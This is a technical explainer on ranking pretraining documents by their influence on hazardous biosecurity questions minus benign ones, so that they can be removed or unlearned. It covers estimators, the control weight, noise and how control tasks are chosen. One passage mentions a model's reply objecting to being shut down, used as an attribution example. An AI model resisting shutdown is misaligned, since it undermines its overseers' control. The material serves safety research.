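# Choosing Training Documents to Remove by Their Influence on Hazardous Tasks Minus Their Influence on Benign Tasks

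## How influence scores trace a capability to training documents

Training data attribution estimates which training documents gave a model which abilities. Researchers use it to debug models and to decide what text belongs in the next training run. It might also help a developer build a language model without a hazardous capability, such as detailed knowledge of a biosecurity subject. The developer would score each document by how much it helps on hazardous tasks minus how much it helps on comparable benign tasks, then remove the highest-scoring documents. No published experiment appears to have carried out this whole procedure on hazardous knowledge in a pretraining corpus, the large body of general text on which a model first trains. The closest full test concerns toxic language. For hazardous knowledge, the evidence comes from studies of the procedure's separate parts.

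The developer starts with a training corpus and a set of hazard tasks, which are questions that a model with the capability answers well and a model without it answers badly. A typical example is the biosecurity part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark that stands in for hazardous knowledge. The developer must then choose a forget set, meaning the documents to remove before training or to target afterwards through unlearning. Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. Choosing the forget set is hard because the corpus is large. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched all 365 million passages of C4, a collection of web text.

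Influence scores are meant to find the documents that cause the model to do well on the questions, whatever those documents are about. A keyword search or a classifier can find documents about the hazardous subject, but not whether they have this effect. The direct way to measure the effect would be to retrain the model without each document in turn and see how much worse it does, which for C4 would take 365 million training runs.

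### The influence function

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how fast performance on the hazard tasks would change if a document were given very slightly more weight in training. One can compute this estimate from a single trained model, then extrapolate from it to estimate the effect of removing the document entirely.

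Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on document $z$. The loss is low when the model predicts the text well. Write $L_T$ for the loss on the hazard tasks, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training documents. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to document $z$ and minimise again. At the new minimum the gradient of the total loss is zero, as it was at the old one, and solving that condition shows that the parameters move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. The task loss changes by the task gradient times this movement. Reversing the sign, so that a fall in loss counts as help, gives the influence score:

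$$I(z,T) = \nabla L_T(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ gives the rate at which the loss on the document changes with each parameter, which determines the direction in which the document pushes the model. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The same push moves the parameters much less where the curvature is strong than where it is weak, because strong curvature means that even a small move would noticeably raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. Multiplying the document gradient by the inverse of $H$ therefore converts the push into a change in the parameters, and multiplying by the task gradient $\nabla L_T$ converts that change into an effect on the hazard tasks.

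A toy model with two parameters shows why the middle term matters. The task gradient is (1, 1), and the training loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. A document with gradient (4, 0) has a dot product of 4 with the task gradient, while a document with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Dividing each component by its curvature changes the scores to 0.4 and 2, which reverses the order of the two documents.

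A positive score means that the document helps the model with the task. Removing the document corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that the task loss will rise by $I(z,T)/n$. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use this sign convention and note that Koh and Liang's original has the opposite one. Readers who compare papers have to check the sign, because reversing it puts the least helpful documents at the top of the ranking.

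### One score for a whole set of questions

A single question is a poor stand-in for a capability, since the score will reflect its particular wording and its particular answer. Fortunately the task loss can be any smooth function of the parameters. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, list the average loss over a validation set among the usual choices. For $m$ questions $q_1,\dots,q_m$ the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, and the score follows suit:

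$$\nabla L_T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L(q_j), \qquad I(z,T) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} I(z,q_j)$$

For each question, the loss normally covers only the words of the answer, with the question as context. The developer averages the gradients of these losses into one vector, multiplies it once by the inverse Hessian, and takes its dot product with the gradient of every document. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library, and one of its example configurations does nearly this. It averages the gradients of WMDP's biosecurity questions and scores a public pretraining mixture against the result.

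Because the score is an average over questions, a document that helps on five questions and hurts equally on five others scores zero. Questions with large gradients also count for more, unless the developer first scales every gradient to the same length.

Most of the computation goes into the gradients of the training documents. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to language models with tens of billions of parameters. They estimated that computing gradients for an entire corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so they scanned about 10 million sequences per experiment and used each pass over the data for many queries.

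### What estimators put in place of the Hessian

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and columns, which makes it too large to store or invert. An estimator is a method that approximates influence scores without this matrix and without retraining for every document.

Gradient similarity compares the direction of the document's gradient with that of the task gradient, usually after compressing both, and does not use the curvature. It requires computing one gradient per document. It would score the two documents in the toy example above equally, because their gradients lie at the same angle to the task gradient.

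Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, first divides each component of a gradient by its typical size, then uses random projection to compress the gradient to about 65,000 numbers. It corrects the result with a small matrix that stands in for the Hessian and is built from the gradients of training documents and task questions, then scales it to length one. Because the compressed gradients do not depend on the question, a developer can store them and reuse them for new tasks, though those for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

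K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these matrices takes little compute. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvature in each direction, and Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

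*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes influence without the Hessian. It replays the training run backwards, step by step, and adds up how each document's weight affected the final loss through every update. The result is the exact derivative for that run, called a metagradient. One metagradient yields a prediction for every possible subset of the training data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

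An exact metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so calculating one for every question quickly becomes impractical. Averaging a thousand questions into one loss reduces the work to a single metagradient. Two other requirements are harder to work around. The developer must have the intermediate states of the training run, which rules out the pretraining of most openly released models. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in a document's weight must not make the derivative jump, and many standard recipes fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom's remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, which leaves the documents from those early steps without a score. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), the source of the underlying algorithm, applied it to models of up to 2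 billion parameters.

Quirke and colleagues advise practitioners to get as close to MAGIC as their budget allows, and mention filtering biosecurity knowledge as a case where high accuracy may justify the extra computation. In their fine-tuning comparison, MAGIC predicted retraining results far better than estimators that require less computation. So far, however, researchers have managed to run only those less demanding estimators on a full pretraining corpus.

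### Assumptions that neural networks violate

The derivation above assumes that the model is at a unique minimum of its training loss. A large network is not. Many settings of its parameters fit the data equally well, so the loss does not curve in some directions and $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, because further training would be expensive and could lead to overfitting. Away from a minimum, the curvature can be negative, and the formula no longer has its original meaning.

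The usual repair substitutes a related matrix that never has negative curvature (the Gauss-Newton Hessian) and adds a small constant, called damping, to make it invertible. This works numerically but changes what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the repaired formula estimates how a finished model would shift if one document were given slightly more weight while a penalty kept the model's parameters and outputs close to where they were. A developer choosing a forget set would rather know what the model would be like if it had never seen the document. Grosse and colleagues expect the local estimate to miss large nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and they did not test how well it captures the training effects that people care about.

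Two training runs on the same documents also produce different models if the starting parameters or the order of the data differ, and this variation can be much larger than the effect of a single document. Ilyas and Engstrom hold both fixed and predict how that one run would have turned out with different training documents. A developer about to train a new model needs a document's average effect over many possible runs, and can approximate it by repeating the calculation with several random seeds.

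Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found mostly poor results. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the definition of influence functions, since a change in parameters does not necessarily change behaviour. The later success of MAGIC suggests that approximation causes much of the problem, because the exact derivative predicts the effects of small random removals almost perfectly. It does not answer the objection about behaviour, because Ilyas and Engstrom predicted losses on test examples, and a model can assign a slightly lower probability to an answer and still give it.

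### Why scores do not simply add up

Influence scores rate documents one at a time, but a forget set may contain thousands. The natural shortcut is to add up their scores, and Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their library assume this sum approximates the influence of the whole set.

The effect of removing several documents together need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. If two nearly identical web pages contain the same fact, removing either one changes little because the model can still learn the fact from the other. Removing both takes the fact away, so the sum of the two separate effects is far too small. The sum can also be too large. If one page introduces a technical term, another uses it to explain a method, and the model needs both, then removing either page destroys the ability, and the sum counts the same loss twice.

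Heo and colleagues trace the additivity to the mathematics of the estimate. The standard score keeps only the linear part of the task loss, and linear effects always add. Their correction keeps the next term as well. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ be the displacement associated with document $z_i$, and let $H_T$ be the curvature of the task loss. Removing the set $S$ then changes the task loss by approximately

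$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L_T^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^\top H_T\,u_j$$

The first sum is the total of the scores. The second runs over pairs of documents, and a pair usually adds a positive amount when both documents move the model in similar ways. Removing a group of similar documents that help on the hazard tasks therefore damages the capability more than you would expect from the total of their scores. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of documents, so a set of 1,000 has 1,000 terms in the first sum and a million in the second.

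On six small combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to an image classifier, the corrected estimate matched the results of real group removals substantially better than the plain sum did. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter language model, where it beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing by plain influence did worse there than choosing at random, because the top of the ranking filled up with near-duplicates. That experiment added data, so it did not test removal from a pretraining corpus. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also treats additive group influence as able to hide structure within the group.

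MAGIC has a milder form of the same weakness. Its predictions are nearly perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom drop a random 1% of the training data, but they get worse as the share rises to 20%, because a linear extrapolation becomes less accurate the further it goes. The effect of removing a forget set is probably harder to predict than the effect of removing a random subset of the same size. Documents in a forget set all scored high on the same tasks, so they tend to resemble each other, and the pair terms are largest for similar documents.

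Removing a small set of documents is unlikely to remove a capability. Grosse and colleagues express influence as the change in the log-probability of a whole answer from adding one more copy of a document to the training data. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and for the eight answers they plotted, no sequence reached 1, which would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many documents combined. Influence was still uneven. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

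*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) points out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate of the effect of one does not justify another. The same caution seems to apply to unlearning, which starts from a model that has already been trained on all the documents. To find out what removal does, the developer has to run a retraining test, which means training a new model without the forget set and measuring what it has lost.

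### Why ordinary texts rank high

To answer a hazard question, the model needs grammar, common words and some familiarity with the format, as well as knowledge of the hazardous subject. The task gradient contains directions for all of these. Training on any fluent document moves the model slightly along the general directions, so the document gets a positive score even if it never mentions the hazardous subject.

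Averaging influence scores over many questions reduces the effect of details peculiar to single questions, such as an unusual name. It keeps the effect of what the questions share, which includes their multiple-choice format as well as their subject.

Model size affects which training documents score highest. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training sequences that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences all shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were at best vaguely related to its meaning. They included passages about Anglican bishops in colonial America and coalition politics in Israel. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few words with the reply but dealt with related themes. One was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer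 talks with its crew before a separation. A developer who computes scores on a small model to save money may therefore get a ranking based on shared words rather than related meaning.

Large gradients can also make irrelevant documents rank highly. A document's gradient is a sum over its words, so a long or repetitive text can build up a large total from many weak connections. Chang and colleagues found that long, irrelevant passages often ranked highest unless they scaled every gradient to length one. They also kept finding texts that mimicked the template of their questions. To counter this, they included the questions' gradients in the substitute Hessian, which gave less weight to directions common to all the questions.

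Neither correction was complete. When TrackStar was used to find the source of the model's knowledge that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top result was a podcast announcement about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Scaling can also favour very short texts, in which a single name makes up most of the gradient. In one of Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for factual questions were fragments without a finite verb, such as a city and a date. Grosse and colleagues found another kind of irrelevant text, whose influence came from only a few words. They set these cases aside as probably spurious and left open whether an error in the algorithm or a real effect had produced them.

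*Concept Influence* (2026) attributes part of the problem to measuring influence on the loss for particular examples, which ties the scores too closely to the syntax of the prompt. It proposes measuring influence on the activation of a chosen concept inside the model instead. This could make the ranking more specific if the developer can first locate the concept.

The high scores of some ordinary texts are accurate, though. Chang and colleagues found that passages stating a fact often raise the model's probability of giving it less than texts that merely make a name or a type of answer more familiar. A general document near the top of the list may therefore contribute to the hazardous capability, and removing it would also reduce ordinary competence. Matlin and colleagues report that a plain influence ranking failed in this way on toxicity, where common function words and outlier words inflated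 the scores of harmless documents. Since grammar and question format also help on benign questions, a second set of questions without the hazardous subject can be used to estimate their share of the score.

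## What subtracting benign influence does to the score

Control tasks are benign questions that call on the same general skills as the hazard tasks without the hazardous knowledge. The contrastive score subtracts a document's influence on the control tasks from its influence on the hazard tasks:

$$C_\lambda(z) = I(z,\text{hazard}) - \lambda\, I(z,\text{control})$$

The control weight $\lambda$ determines how much a document's help with benign questions lowers its score. At $\lambda = 0$, the score is just the document's influence on hazardous tasks. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with $\lambda = 1$ to find toxic text in training data.

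Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, had already defined such a difference to trace a model's mistakes, for example in summaries of news articles. They subtracted a training example's influence on the corrected output from its influence on the mistaken one. The subtraction changes little in a two-class problem, because raising the probability of one answer lowers that of the other. But a text generator has many possible outputs, so an example can make both the mistake and the correction more likely. Removing such an example may not make the model prefer the correction.

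### Subtracting the gradients first

The influence score is linear in the task gradient, so subtracting two scores gives the same result as subtracting the two task gradients and scoring once. Write $g_h$ and $g_c$ for the average gradients of the hazard and control tasks, and $g_z$ for the document's gradient:

$$C_\lambda(z)=g_h^\top H^{-1}g_z-\lambda\,g_c^\top H^{-1}g_z=(g_h-\lambda g_c)^\top H^{-1}g_z$$

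Subtracting benign influence adds almost no computation. The developer averages the gradients for each set of questions, subtracts the benign average from the hazardous one, and makes the same pass over the corpus that plain influence requires. Coalson and colleagues put that pass at 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for a billion tokens and a billion-parameter model. They cut this to 7.5 hours by batching the gradients, lowering the numerical precision and scoring with a model of 160 million parameters.

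Storing the two scores separately is still useful, because the developer can then try other values of $\lambda$ without a second pass. According to *Gradient Atoms* (2026), attributing $Q$ behaviours to $N$ documents takes $Q \times N$ comparisons. Here $Q$ is two, however many questions each set contains, and each comparison takes little time once the document's gradient has been computed. The choice matters more with MAGIC, because storing the scores separately requires two metagradients instead of one.

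The equation holds only if both scores use the same model and the same $H$. TrackStar builds its substitute Hessian partly from the questions, so separate runs on hazard and control tasks would use different matrices, and the difference between their scores would not be the influence on any single quantity. Each task gradient can be scaled to length one before subtracting, but this changes the control weight from $\lambda$ to $\lambda\lVert g_h\rVert/\lVert g_c\rVert$.

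### Extra help and total help

Suppose that both task gradients contain a shared part $s$, which might stand for grammar and the multiple-choice format. Then $g_h = s + h$ and $g_c = s + c$, where $h$ and $c$ are specific to one set of tasks. Subtracting gives

$$g_h-\lambda g_c=(1-\lambda)\,s+h-\lambda c$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the shared part of the influence cancels. At $\lambda = 0.5$ half of it remains, and above 1 it turns negative, so teaching ordinary grammar lowers a page's score.

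This algebra works for any vector $s$, since $h$ and $c$ are whatever is left over. In practice, the control tasks determine what counts as shared. Subtracting benign influence removes most of what a document's score gains from teaching general microbiology if the control tasks include questions on that subject, but little of it if they are all about cooking.

At $\lambda = 1$ the score measures how much more a document helps with the hazard than with benign work. It does not measure how much the document helps with the hazard in total. Five invented documents show the difference:

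| Document | Hazard influence | Control influence | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar page | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Microbiology textbook | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Specialist hazard paper | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ecology lecture | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.45 | −0.125 |
| Unrelated blog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.025 |

Plain influence ranks the grammar page first, then the textbook, the specialist paper, the ecology lecture and the blog. With $\lambda = 1$ the specialist paper leads by a wide margin, followed by the textbook, the grammar page, the blog and the lecture. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the paper still leads, but the grammar page is a close second, just ahead of the textbook. The paper takes first place once $\lambda$ passes about 0.38, so a developer who wanted only the top document would not need a precise value. Which document comes second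 depends on $\lambda$ more closely, because the textbook and the grammar page swap places at about 0.56.

The five documents have a total hazard influence of 2.55. If effects added up, removing only the specialist paper would eliminate 0.60 (24%) of that, along with 4% of the total control influence. The textbook and the grammar page, which supply two thirds of the hazard influence, would stay in the corpus. Removing the textbook as well would raise the loss to 55% of hazard influence and 34% of control influence. The subtraction identifies the document whose hazard influence most exceeds its control influence, but it does not determine whether the remaining 1.95 is enough to sustain the hazard.

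A document with hazard influence 0.05 and control influence −0.60 scores 0.65 at $\lambda = 1$ because it makes the model worse at benign questions. This puts it above the specialist paper, even though removing it would hardly affect the hazard. A minimum on hazard influence alone would keep such documents out of the forget set.

The opposite error can happen when a web page contains both hazardous and ordinary material. The score is also linear in the document's gradient, so a page that combined the specialist paper with the ecology lecture would score about 0.05, the sum of their scores. It would rank below the textbook even though it contains the whole paper. Scoring shorter passages, or single tokens as Coalson and colleagues do, avoids this error.

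How much the subtraction changes a ranking depends on the tasks. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence, and then by that influence minus their influence on an incorrect version ("The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself"). The two rankings were fairly similar for facts, "there is" sentences and certain questions, but they found the subtraction essential for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore" that normally need a negation.

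*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) gives an example closer to safety. It ranks ordinary fine-tuning examples by how closely their gradients match those of harmful examples, then fine-tunes a model on the 100 highest or lowest. With this ranking alone, even the lowest-ranked examples made the model comply with many harmful requests. When the ranking also accounted for similarity to safe examples, training on the top 100 gave harmful requests a higher success rate, up from 46.6% to 66.5% on one dataset and from 4.9% to 53.3% on another. These experiments added the selected examples to a finished model's training, so they are stronger evidence for the ranking than for removal.

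### Setting the control weight

The derivation does not fix $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes sense when the shared part has the same size in both task gradients. This is nearly true of Sindlinger and colleagues' sentence pairs, because the two sentences in each pair differ very little. With two separate question sets, the size of the shared part may differ more, for example because one set has longer answers and therefore larger gradients. If the control gradient contained $2s$ instead of $s$, $\lambda = 1$ would leave $-s$, and $\lambda = 0.5$ would cancel the shared part.

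One remedy is to scale both sets of scores to equal spread before subtracting. If $d_h$ and $d_c$ are the standard deviations of the hazard and control scores across the corpus, then

$$\frac{I(z,\text{hazard})}{d_h}-\frac{I(z,\text{control})}{d_c}=\frac{1}{d_h}\left(I(z,\text{hazard})-\frac{d_h}{d_c}\,I(z,\text{control})\right)$$

The factor in front does not affect the ranking, so this is ordinary subtraction with $\lambda = d_h/d_c$. For the five documents, the spreads are almost equal and $\lambda$ is 0.99. In a real corpus, a few documents with very large gradients could dominate either spread, and estimation error widens both.

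Projection uses the gradients themselves. It chooses $\lambda$ so that a step of training on the control tasks would, to a first approximation, have no effect on the combined target:

$$(g_h-\lambda g_c)^\top H^{-1}g_c=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{g_h^\top H^{-1}g_c}{g_c^\top H^{-1}g_c}$$

Projecting out the control gradient is a form of subtraction. It gives $g_h - \lambda g_c$, where $\lambda$ is the influence that the control tasks would have on the hazard tasks if they were training documents, divided by the influence they would have on themselves. If the two gradients are identical, $\lambda$ is 1 and every document scores zero, while if they are unrelated, $\lambda$ is 0 and the ranking is the same as without subtraction. A negative $\lambda$ would raise the scores of documents that help on the control tasks, so a developer would presumably set it to zero.

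When $H$ is computed from the documents' own gradients, as in several estimators, the projection weight is also the slope of a line through the origin fitted to the documents' hazard scores against their control scores, so the developer can calculate it from stored scores. If the five documents are treated as the whole corpus, the weight is 0.91, which ranks them in the same order as $\lambda = 1$.

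Projection removes only part of the shared influence. Suppose that $s$, $h$ and $c$ are unrelated and that $s$ and $c$ are equally large, all measured through $H^{-1}$. The formula then gives $\lambda = 0.5$, and half of the shared part stays in the score. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would remove all of it but would also subtract all of $c$, which pushes the page containing both the paper and the lecture so far down. A larger $\lambda$ therefore protects ordinary documents better but risks missing hazardous passages inside benign pages.

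### When subtraction adds noise

Influence scores are estimates, and the difference between two estimates can be less reliable than either. Let $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviations of the errors in the two scores, and $\rho$ the correlation between those errors. The error in the contrastive score then has the variance

$$\sigma_h^2+\lambda^2\sigma_c^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_c$$

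Subtraction reduces the noise only when the correlation $\rho$ between the errors is greater than $\lambda\sigma_c/(2\sigma_h)$. If the two scores are equally noisy, $\rho$ must be above 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and above 0.25 for $\lambda = 0.5$. If equally noisy scores have independent errors, subtraction at $\lambda = 1$ doubles the variance.

The two scores are probably correlated, because both use the same document gradient, the same trained model and the same approximate Hessian. Subtracting one score from the other removes the part they share, along with any error these introduce into that part. A developer who averages scores over several trained models, as *TRAK* (2023) does, should use the same models for both scores so that errors common to both can cancel. Errors from the choice of questions do not cancel, because the hazard and control questions are different samples, but larger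 sets of questions reduce these errors.

Subtracting benign influence also shrinks the quantity being estimated. Suppose the hazard and benign influence scores each have an error of 0.10. The textbook's hazard influence of 0.80 is eight times its error, but its contrastive score at $\lambda = 1$ is only 0.10. If the two errors are independent, the contrastive score has an error of 0.14, which is larger than the score itself. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, that error falls to about 0.045, and the score is about twice its error.

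In a large corpus, noise also moves irrelevant documents to the top of the ranking. Under the unrealistic assumption that each of C4's 365 million passages has a true contrastive score of zero and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.14, more than 70,000 would score above the specialist paper's true 0.50 by chance. If the correlation were 0.9, essentially none would.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for hazardous knowledge. Published accuracy figures for single scores suggest that estimators that need less computation have large errors. Across 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, Quirke and colleagues found that predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.98 for MAGIC, but only 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Ladhak and colleagues found that contrastive scores for data errors were very precise at the top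 of the list but deteriorated when used to find more than half of the errors. They improved the results by training a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, which smooths out some of the error in individual scores.

### Dividing by a document's overall effect

It is also possible to reduce general influence without any control tasks. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, noticed that plain influence returned the same few unusual training examples for many different predictions. They asked which example would most change a prediction if none could change the model as a whole by more than a fixed amount. An example that affects everything soon reaches that limit. One version of their answer divides the influence score by the square root of the document's influence on itself:

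$$\frac{I(z,T)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}$$

Barshan and colleagues found the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence selected only 4,869 different images in total, while relative influence selected about 26,400. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they removed the top training example for each of 100 test images and retrained. Removing the examples chosen by relative influence changed the model's parameters and losses about a tenth as much as removing those chosen by plain influence.

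Chang and colleagues note that scaling gradients to length one, as TrackStar does, amounts to this division. When they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of facts, the scaling raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266. This measure is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first.

The division corrects for how much a document affects the model, but not for whether the effect is hazardous or benign. If the textbook and the specialist paper had the same overall effect, division would leave them in the same order (0.80 to 0.60), while subtraction reverses it. A developer can combine the methods by dividing the contrastive score by $\sqrt{I(z,z)}$, which can reorder documents but never turns a negative score positive. The divided scores no longer estimate how much the loss would rise after removal, so the developer still needs the undivided scores for that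 estimate.

### Building the benign tasks into the Hessian

TrackStar's mixed Hessian discounts whole directions in the space of gradients. With $\mu$ for the mixing weight, the matrix is

$$R=\mu R_{\text{task}}+(1-\mu)R_{\text{train}}$$

$R_{\text{train}}$ records which directions are common among the gradients of training documents, and $R_{\text{task}}$ does the same for the questions. Chang and colleagues set $\mu$ so that the inverse of $R$ downweights roughly the 1,000 most prominent directions among the questions, out of about 65,000, which required a $\mu$ of 0.90 for the Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4. Using $R_{\text{task}}$ alone would give too much weight to directions that are rare among the questions.

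The mixture raised the mean reciprocal rank on the Wikipedia sentences from 0.295 to 0.365. It also slightly increased how much one further training step on the retrieved sentences affected the model's answers. In theory it could have reduced this effect, because the correction discounts documents with a broad influence on the task. Chang and colleagues concluded that the corrections were removing noise, so at least some of the broad influence in plain scores is probably estimation error.

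Chang and colleagues' questions concerned thousands of unrelated facts and had little in common except the template. Questions about one hazardous subject also share the subject, so a matrix built from them would discount the knowledge that the developer wants to trace. The developer could use control tasks instead, since Chang and colleagues mention that $R_{\text{task}}$ could be built from any examples that define what is less relevant.

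That brings the method back to subtraction. In the simplest case the developer adds only the average control gradient to a base matrix $A$, with strength $\alpha$, so that $R = A + \alpha g_c g_c^\top$. A standard formula for inverting such a sum gives, before any scaling to length one,

$$g_h^\top R^{-1}g_z=I_A(z,\text{hazard})-\frac{\alpha\,g_h^\top A^{-1}g_c}{1+\alpha\,g_c^\top A^{-1}g_c}\;I_A(z,\text{control})$$

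where $I_A$ is influence computed with $A$ in place of the Hessian. The fraction plays the part of $\lambda$, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the projection weight. The full $R_{\text{task}}$ uses the gradient of every question instead of their average, so it can discount many benign directions at once, each by a different amount. A single subtraction works only along the average.

### Selection by cross-entropy difference

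The idea of ranking text by the difference between a specific score and a general one is older than its use with influence functions. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted news text that would help a language model predict speeches in the European Parliament. They trained one small model on parliamentary speeches and another on a random sample of the news, then scored each news sentence $s$ by

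$$H_{\text{speech}}(s)-H_{\text{news}}(s)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy per word, which is low when a model predicts the sentence well. They kept the sentences with the lowest scores. A model trained on all the news had a perplexity of 135 on unseen speeches (lower is better). Training on the 36% of the news selected by the speech model alone lowered this to 124, and training on less than 7% selected by the difference lowered it to 101. Without dividing by the number of words, the ranking favoured very short sentences and was not significantly better than random selection.

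Ladhak and colleagues' estimator connects this method with influence. They start from one trained model and make two copies, training one briefly on mistaken outputs and the other on corrected ones, then compare how well the copies predict each training example. With hazard and control tasks in place of the outputs, and a single training step of size $\eta$ for each copy, the difference in loss on document $z$ is

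$$\ell(z;\theta_{\text{control}})-\ell(z;\theta_{\text{hazard}})\approx\eta\,(g_h-g_c)^\top g_z$$

This is the contrastive score with $\lambda = 1$ and no curvature correction. It is faster to compute because it requires only the training documents' losses, not their gradients.

*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) aims to improve on Moore and Lewis's method. According to its abstract, one weakness of that method is that it treats the two bodies of text as opposite ends of a spectrum. If both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the method can't rank them. The contrastive score at $\lambda = 1$ has the same weakness. As the control tasks become more like the hazard tasks, the true differences between documents' contrastive scores shrink towards zero, while errors that the hazard and control scores don't share remain.

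## How the benign control tasks are chosen

The choice of control tasks determines what counts as hazardous, because subtracting their influence cancels whatever they share with the hazardous tasks. If the control tasks are questions from a microbiology course, for example, only knowledge beyond that course counts as hazardous.

To compare different controls, it helps to split the hazard gradient into rough layers:

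$$g_h = g_{\text{language}} + g_{\text{format}} + g_{\text{field}} + g_{\text{hazard}}$$

Real gradients do not separate this neatly, but a control that more closely resembles the hazard tasks still cancels more of the layers. A control that is too different leaves benign documents high in the ranking, while one that is too similar cancels part of the hazard signal.

### General web text

The control that takes the least work is ordinary prose, such as Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because the developer can use the loss on the text instead of writing questions. Subtracting influence on Wikitext lowers the ranking of the grammar page and other fluent writing that makes the model better at everything. It has little effect on the ranking of biology documents, or of quiz pages, since encyclopaedia articles rarely contain lettered answer options. The microbiology textbook stays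 near the top, as would a review of vaccine safety. The resulting forget set is close to what a topic filter for biology would have selected, plus some quizzes.

Unlearning research gives some idea of how much benign knowledge can be lost. Many unlearning methods use a forget corpus, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain corpus, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The retain corpus serves roughly the same purpose as control tasks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Wikitext as the retain corpus. Their method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, the model's college biology score hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. They explain that with Wikitext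 as the retain corpus, the method could not determine exactly which knowledge to keep. More recent work, such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), still pairs the WMDP forget corpora with Wikitext.

Li and colleagues assembled retain corpora for each subject but chose not to use them. Their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because training on similar text could teach the model the same knowledge again. This reason does not apply to influence scores, because computing them does not involve training the model on the control tasks.

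Another drawback of using web text as a control is that its loss covers every word, not just an answer. Its gradient can therefore differ greatly in size from the hazard gradient, so $\lambda = 1$ may not cancel the language layer.

### Benign questions in the same format

Multiple-choice questions about law or history are almost as easy to obtain. Li and colleagues' evaluation software formats MMLU and WMDP questions the same way, so a developer could take the control tasks from MMLU and leave out the biology subjects. The hazardous and benign losses would then each cover a single answer letter, which makes their gradients easier to compare.

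This control lowers the scores of quiz pages, answer keys, exam advice and general prose, but documents about biology keep most of their score. The failure is easy to overlook because the top of the ranking would consist of biology documents, without the grammar pages and stray quizzes that indicate a bad ranking. Yet most of these documents could be harmless. If they were removed, the model would lose its competence in biology, and its performance on the control tasks would not show the loss because none of them concerns biology.

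### Benign questions from the same field

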